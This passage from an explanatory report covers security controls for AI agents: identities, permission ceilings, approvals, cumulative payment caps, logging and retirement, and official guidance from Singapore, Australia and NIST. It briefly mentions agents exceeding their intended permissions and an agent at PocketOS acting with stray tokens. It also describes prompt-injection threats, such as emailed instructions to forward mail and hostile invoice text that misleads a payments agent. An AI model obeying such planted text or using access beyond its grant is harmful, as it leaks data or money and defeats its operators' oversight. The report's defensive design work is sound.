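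Surveys by other organisations give widely different figures for shared credentials. In June 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 107 organisations with more than 100 employees for *The agent security gap*. About a third gave every agent its own limited identity, and 69% had agents that shared credentials, according to a summary of the results, *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026). In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of heads of information security, only 21% of organisations used shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access.

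| Source | Who paid | Agents have their own identity | Agents share credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Aembit | 36% | 43%, through a shared or generic service account |
| Gravitee's report | Gravitee | 21.9% | 45.6%, through shared keys between agents |
| VentureBeat | VentureBeat | About a third | 69% |
| Okta | Okta | No comparable figure | 21%, including broad service accounts |

These figures don't necessarily contradict one another. A company that gives most of its agents separate identities but lets two share a key could answer yes to a question about any sharing and no to one about its usual practice. The respondents also differ in what they know. A head of security may know the policy, while an engineer may know which agents share a key. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents were unsure how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials.

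Most of the money for this research comes from companies that sell a remedy. Besides Aembit's survey, the Cloud Security Alliance ran one for Strata, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), and another for Zenity, which sells a security platform for AI. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations reported seeing agents exceed their intended permissions. Akeyless, another company in the field, had a research firm question 400 people for its *State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (2026). A sponsor can get a result that suits it without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask and which answer to put in the headline. VentureBeat had no such product to sell, and its survey still found widespread sharing, though with 107 respondents its figure for separate identities could easily be nine points too high or too low.

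### Separating the effect of the name

None of these surveys shows whether organisations that share credentials suffer more harm. VentureBeat's respondents reported widespread sharing, and 54% reported a security incident or near miss involving an agent. The rate was 63% among companies with at least 1,000 employees, which probably run more agents and have more staff looking for problems. Even if companies that share credentials had more incidents, their size might explain it.

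A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks under three arrangements: using a person's login, using its own identity with identical permissions, and using its own identity with only the permissions each task needs. Some tasks would contain hostile text or a misleading error message. Researchers would count harmful actions and time how long an investigator took to identify both the agent and the person it was working for. Comparing the first two arrangements would measure the effect of a separate identity, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of narrower permissions.

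Okta's test with the salary server was fairly close to a fair test, but it changed the agent's identity and the permission check together, so it could not separate their effects. It also counted the tokens the server issued, not what an agent did with them. If the four incidents are a guide, the first two arrangements in a fair test would produce about the same number of harmful actions, but the investigator would finish sooner in the second.

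## Which controls does a given agent need?

An organisation can choose most of an agent's controls by establishing four facts before the agent starts work: whether a person fixed its steps in advance, whose authority it uses, whether it reaches outside the organisation's systems, and how easily someone can undo its actions. These facts don't depend on how the agent is listed in the directory.

### Four questions to ask

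It is worth asking first whether the task needs an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) suggests considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. If the task does seem to need an agent, the questions are these:

1. Did a person fix the steps in advance? If so, treat the software as a script: review the code, test it and run it under its own service account. If a model chooses the steps, give the software its own identity and limit it through permissions, because nobody can review its actions beforehand.
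2. Whose authority does it use? If it works for a person, limit it to the overlap between her permissions and its own, and to what she has granted for the task. If it works for the organisation, write down the policy that takes her place, and who approved it.
3. Does it reach outside the organisation's systems? If it reads text from outsiders, assume that some of the text is hostile and remove any permission the agent can do without. If it can send anything out, restrict the destinations.
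4. Can someone undo its actions? If so, a log and regular checks may be enough. If not, put an approval, a delay or a cap in front of the action.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists access to external systems as a factor that makes harm both more likely, since outside text may contain a prompt injection, and more severe, since the agent can leak data or disrupt someone else's system. In one of its case studies, a company called Stability Solutions gives its 26 internal agents as much company information as possible. But it gave the agent that answers outsiders' questions a separate, selected set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before that agent reads them.

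People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. Dayos, a company that automates office work, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent. The company scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes and releases to live systems.

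According to IMDA, Dayos regards every action in the automatic group as reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, an administrator can reset it again but can't take back what the impostor has already read. An organisation should therefore ask whether it can undo an action's consequences, which is harder than undoing the change itself. Dayos was right to score types of ticket instead of the agent as a whole, since the same agent may be able to take both harmless and dangerous actions.

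### Four agents compared

The table applies the questions to four pieces of software. The document-sorting job reads a type code on each scanned file and moves the file to the matching folder.

| | Document-sorting job | Personal email assistant | Unattended payments agent | Coding agent with live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps fixed in advance? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whose authority? | The organisation's | Its user's | The organisation's | Usually an engineer's |
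| Reaches outside? | No | Reads and sends email | Reads invoices, sends money | Reads web pages and downloaded code |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by moving files back | Drafts yes, sent messages no | Rarely | Code changes mostly, deleted data often not |
| Suitable identity | Plain service account | Its own, with authority from the user | Its own, with authority from a payment policy | Its own, separate from the engineer's login |

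The email assistant can read its user's mail and write drafts without asking, because a bad draft does little harm until someone sends it. Sending needs more care, because anyone who knows the user's address can email hostile instructions to the assistant, such as to forward the month's correspondence. The mail system could hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it, and ask for her approval if she has never written to the recipient. The assistant shouldn't be able to change mailbox settings, because a forwarding rule would keep leaking mail after the assistant had stopped.

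The payments agent runs at two in the morning, when nobody is available to approve payments. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, so a payment that needs approval should wait until the office opens. The bank details should come from supplier records that the agent can't edit.

The coding agent has the widest range of actions. It can work fairly freely on a test copy of the system, because engineers can restore earlier code from version control. For high-impact actions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that the agent receives only when it needs them. For example, a second engineer might approve one change, which would give the agent access to one live system for 30 minutes. The agent must not be able to extend its own privileges, and the company has to remove stray tokens from any files the agent can read, or the agent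 could do what the one at PocketOS did. Deletions should take effect only after a delay.

### Nine controls

The controls come from several of the analogies, so an organisation that used only one analogy would miss some of the controls. The last column gives possible settings for the payments agent.

| Control | Analogy it comes from | Failure it addresses | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | A workload's credential | Nobody can tell which program acted, or stop it without stopping others | One name, plus a number for each running copy |
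| Owner with a successor | An employee's manager and her deputy | The agent keeps running after the person responsible has left | Priya, then Daniel |
| Permission ceiling | A service account's permissions | Hostile text leads the agent to use access it never needed | Existing suppliers only, never above £1,000 per payment |
| Task grant with expiry | A consultant's terms of engagement | Authority for one task is still there during the next | Tonight's list of invoices, until 3am |
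| Approval threshold | An employee's signing limit | A single large or irreversible mistake | A person approves each payment above £200 |
| Cumulative limit | A company card's monthly limit | Many small actions add up to a large loss | £2,000 a night |
| Log | An accountant's ledger | Nobody can reconstruct what happened, or on whose authority | An entry for each payment, which the agent can't alter |
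| Revocation | Cancelling a lost staff badge | Harm continues after someone has noticed it | A check for withdrawal before each payment |
| Retirement | An employee's last day | A forgotten agent keeps its access | An end date of 31 December |

The table requires a named person as owner, because a department can't be reached by phone in the middle of the night and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. IMDA is less strict and would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

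IMDA also advises enforcing limits in the surrounding system where possible, rather than in the agent's instructions. The controls in every row of the table should be enforced this way, because malicious text in an invoice can override an instruction.

### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

A limit of £200 per payment would be cautious for a clerk. Suppose a fraudster deceives her into paying false invoices, and each payment takes her five minutes. If someone stops her after 20 minutes, she will have made four payments, worth at most £800.

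Now suppose that hostile text has misled the payments agent, which makes a payment every 10 seconds, and that the company again needs 20 minutes to revoke its access:

20 × 60 ÷ 10 = 120 payments

120 × £200 = £24,000

Each of these payments is within the limit. The limit protected the company from the clerk's mistakes largely because she worked slowly, though nobody had to specify that when setting it. To hold the agent to the same £800, the company would have to stop it within 40 seconds, barely enough time for a person to read an alert.

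With a cumulative cap of £2,000, the payment system accepts ten payments and refuses the eleventh. In general:

largest loss = the smaller of the cap and (limit per payment × time to revocation ÷ time between payments)

The cap takes effect after 100 seconds even if no one is monitoring the agent. Limiting the agent to one payment a minute would also help, because it could then make only 20 payments, worth £4,000, before revocation. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits partly because they disrupt malicious activity, but a rate limit without a cap still relies on someone noticing the problem.

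Revocation may also take longer than it appears to. The 20 minutes include the time to notice the problem, decide what to do, and wait until every system stops accepting the agent's requests. If the payment system accepts a ten-minute token until it expires, the agent could still make up to 60 payments, or £12,000, even if its access is cancelled at once. ASD describes a similar fault in a hypothetical customer-support agent that relies on authorisation decisions saved when it started. An attacker who takes over one of its components can therefore use account functions that should require a new check each time.

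The cap itself needs careful design:

- A nightly cap renews every night. If an attack begins before Friday's run and nobody notices until after Monday's, the loss can reach £8,000.
- If twenty copies of the agent each have their own £2,000 cap, together they can lose £40,000. The copies need to share one.
- Two copies may check a shared total at the same moment. If they have spent £1,800, each finds £200 remaining and pays it, and the total reaches £2,200. The payment system has to reserve the money before it approves a payment.
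- A busy agent may need a total far above £2,000 for its legitimate work. A separate cap for each supplier then gives better protection, because a fraudster usually has only a few accounts to receive the money.

None of these controls stops a thief who takes £190 a night. To catch that theft, the company still has to compare its payments with its orders.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, limits its payroll agent's bank transfer to base salaries plus a margin, according to an IMDA case study. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets this limit and lists the records the agent may use. Secure hardware checks each action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers, so hostile text can't make it reveal them. The case study gives no results from attacks on the system, but the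 limit should suit a payroll better than a round number would, because the company knows roughly what it owes.

The same calculation applies to other fast actions. An agent that reads one customer record a second can copy 1,200 in 20 minutes. But a cumulative limit doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, such as deleting a database. Such actions need an approval or a delay.

### From registration to retirement

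Priya, who manages accounts payable, registers the payments agent in January, before it has access to anything. The entry names her as owner and Daniel as her successor, and records the agent's purpose, model, instructions, limits and end date. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying access to any agent or key that isn't in such a register. Without that rule, a busy team could skip registration without consequence.

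Before the agent goes live, a tester tries actions that the limits should block, such as paying £1,001 or editing a supplier's record. For the first month the agent only prepares payments, and a clerk sends them. ASD and IMDA advise giving agents more access in stages. Singapore's government technology agency introduced its coding assistants this way, starting with its own employees, low-risk systems and no connections to outside tools.

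From February the agent sends payments itself. Each afternoon a manager approves a list of invoices, and at 2.00 a.m. the scheduler starts a new copy of the agent to pay them. The company's systems check the software and give the copy a number and a credential that expires at 3.00. By 2.15 the copy has usually finished and no longer exists.

An investigator may want to know about that copy two years later, so its records have to be kept somewhere else. The payment system writes them to storage the agent can't change. ASD also wants a person to review any request to delete logs before anything is deleted. Each entry should state who owned the agent that night, which list of invoices it was paying, who approved that list, and which versions of the model and instructions it used. If the entry only referred to the register, an investigator looking up a payment from March might find Daniel's name,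 because the register would have changed since.

Keeping everything the model read is more expensive. ASD says that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, and they may also contain personal information. The company might keep the payment entries for as long as it keeps its other accounts, and the full text for 90 days. An investigator who starts in the fifth month could still find out which copy paid a fraudster and who approved the list, but perhaps not which text misled the agent.

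In June the vendor replaces the model. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review. It suggests that they may need a full review, while small changes to instructions may need only a light one. That distinction is a little risky, because one new sentence in the instructions can also change which tools the agent uses. Priya repeats the January tests, and a clerk goes back to sending the payments for a week.

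Priya resigns in September. If the agent had been using her login, it would have failed when the personnel system closed her account. If it had held a permanent key of its own, it would have kept paying invoices with nobody responsible for it. This agent has its own identity, and its authority comes from the company's payment policy, so it can keep running after she leaves, but only if someone else takes responsibility for it.

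The personnel system should therefore notify the register when she resigns, and the register should send Daniel a request to accept the agent before her last day. He needs time to examine its permissions and the right to reduce them, since it would be unfair to hold him responsible for settings he couldn't change. If he hasn't accepted by the time she leaves, the agent goes back to preparing payments for a clerk to send. An administrator also replaces any key that Priya could have copied and cancels any permission she granted personally. ASD's guide recommends a register but doesn't cover an owner's departure, so companies have to design this step themselves.

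In December the company buys a new payment system and retires the agent. Daniel removes the scheduled job first, because otherwise it would start another copy of the agent. An administrator cancels the agent's credentials, removes its permissions from every connected system and deletes its saved notes, but keeps the log. The register entry also stays, marked as retired, so that nobody can give another agent the same name and confuse the records.

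ASD also recommends periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running. This would reveal a copy that someone restarted for a test and forgot, or an agent that was never registered.

### What official guidance asks for

None of the main official guidance on these controls is binding. Singapore launched its agentic AI framework in January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, which covers the January version, says that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released a more technical addendum on 17 June, which is also not mandatory, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*.

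The joint guide from the six national cyber agencies, dated 1 May 2026, is advisory, and its disclaimer describes it as general material. The Australian agency ASD (2026) was still referring organisations to it in July.

NIST is writing overlays, which are selections from its catalogue of security controls adapted to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. It doesn't yet offer a draft of either, so a vendor that claims to comply with NIST's overlay for agents is referring to an unpublished document. The only outline the project page lists, from NIST (2026), covers predictive AI and assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of controls in place. NIST describes the overlays as guidelines, and organisations may use as much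 or as little of them as they find useful.

The Australian and Singaporean guides would lead to different decisions about the payments agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having a person approve any high-impact action beforehand. A company that followed this advice closely would probably not let an agent send money at night. Singapore's IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good practice.

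The manager's afternoon approval partly satisfies both. She approves known invoices and a known total while she is awake, and the agent can't add to the list. The task still isn't low-risk, so a company bound by contract to follow the joint guide should keep a clerk in charge of sending.

### What the controls cost

Approval is the easiest control to overuse. The manager with 400 payments a day to approve could hardly investigate them all. If 340 of them are below £200, requiring approval only for payments of £200 or more leaves her 60 to examine, with eight minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. The cumulative limits still apply to the payments she no longer reviews.

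IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving by reflex or that the agent makes few bad requests. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% and a careless one rejects none, and a manager could easily mistake that difference for chance. The company could learn more by adding 20 false invoices a month, with a safeguard against paying them, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

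Some products reduce the number of approval requests by remembering earlier answers. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy reads files without asking, and its user's approval to edit files lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approval saves a lot of clicking, but it is a standing permission with the same weakness as a service account's. Tencent therefore has the assistant ask again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for instance because someone has attached a second command to it.

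Containment can replace some approvals. Singapore's government technology agency let its developers use coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake can't spread, so that the agents could run some commands without asking for approval each time.

Checking a sample afterwards takes even less work, and Dayos does this every two weeks for the tickets its agent handles alone. If one ticket in 100 is wrong and a reviewer examines 50, she has about a 40% chance of finding an error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Sampling will eventually reveal a recurring fault, but it will miss most single mistakes, so it suits only actions whose consequences someone can undo.

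Administration also takes time. If a company has 200 agents and spends half an hour reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take 400 hours a year. The drug company MSD limits this work by sorting its agents into five levels of agency and giving the lower levels a lighter review. By default, it also confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's platform, which leaves fewer combinations to test.

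Waiting for approval can itself do harm. A supplier can usually wait until morning for a payment, but a security agent that has found an intruder may need to disconnect a computer at once. The company could let the agent disconnect computers without approval, because an administrator can reconnect them later, but still require approval before it erases anything.

### When a plain service account is enough

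The document-sorting job needs few of these controls. It has no use for a task grant, since every task is the same, or for an approval threshold, since someone can move a file back. A plain service account is enough for software like this if all of the following are true:

- A reviewer can list every action the software can take.
- The software acts for the organisation and never borrows a user's permissions.
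- No other program uses the account.
- The account has only the permissions those actions need.
- Someone can undo the actions and their consequences.

The account still needs an owner, a log and an end date, as good service-account practice already requires.

Using a language model doesn't necessarily change which controls are needed. Suppose the scanned files have no type codes, so a model reads each one and returns "invoice", "contract" or "personnel", and ordinary code moves the file. As with the program that only returned an invoice total, hostile text can cause a wrong answer but can't make the program take any other kind of action. The remaining danger is that a personnel file ends up in a folder the whole company can read, and moving it back wouldn't undo the disclosure. The job should therefore sort files only into folders with equally restricted access, or leave personnel files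 to a person.

If someone later lets the model choose an address, write a message and email the sender whenever a page is missing, the software becomes an agent that sends messages to outsiders. The change may be only a few lines of code, so the reviewer should ask the four questions again before approving it.
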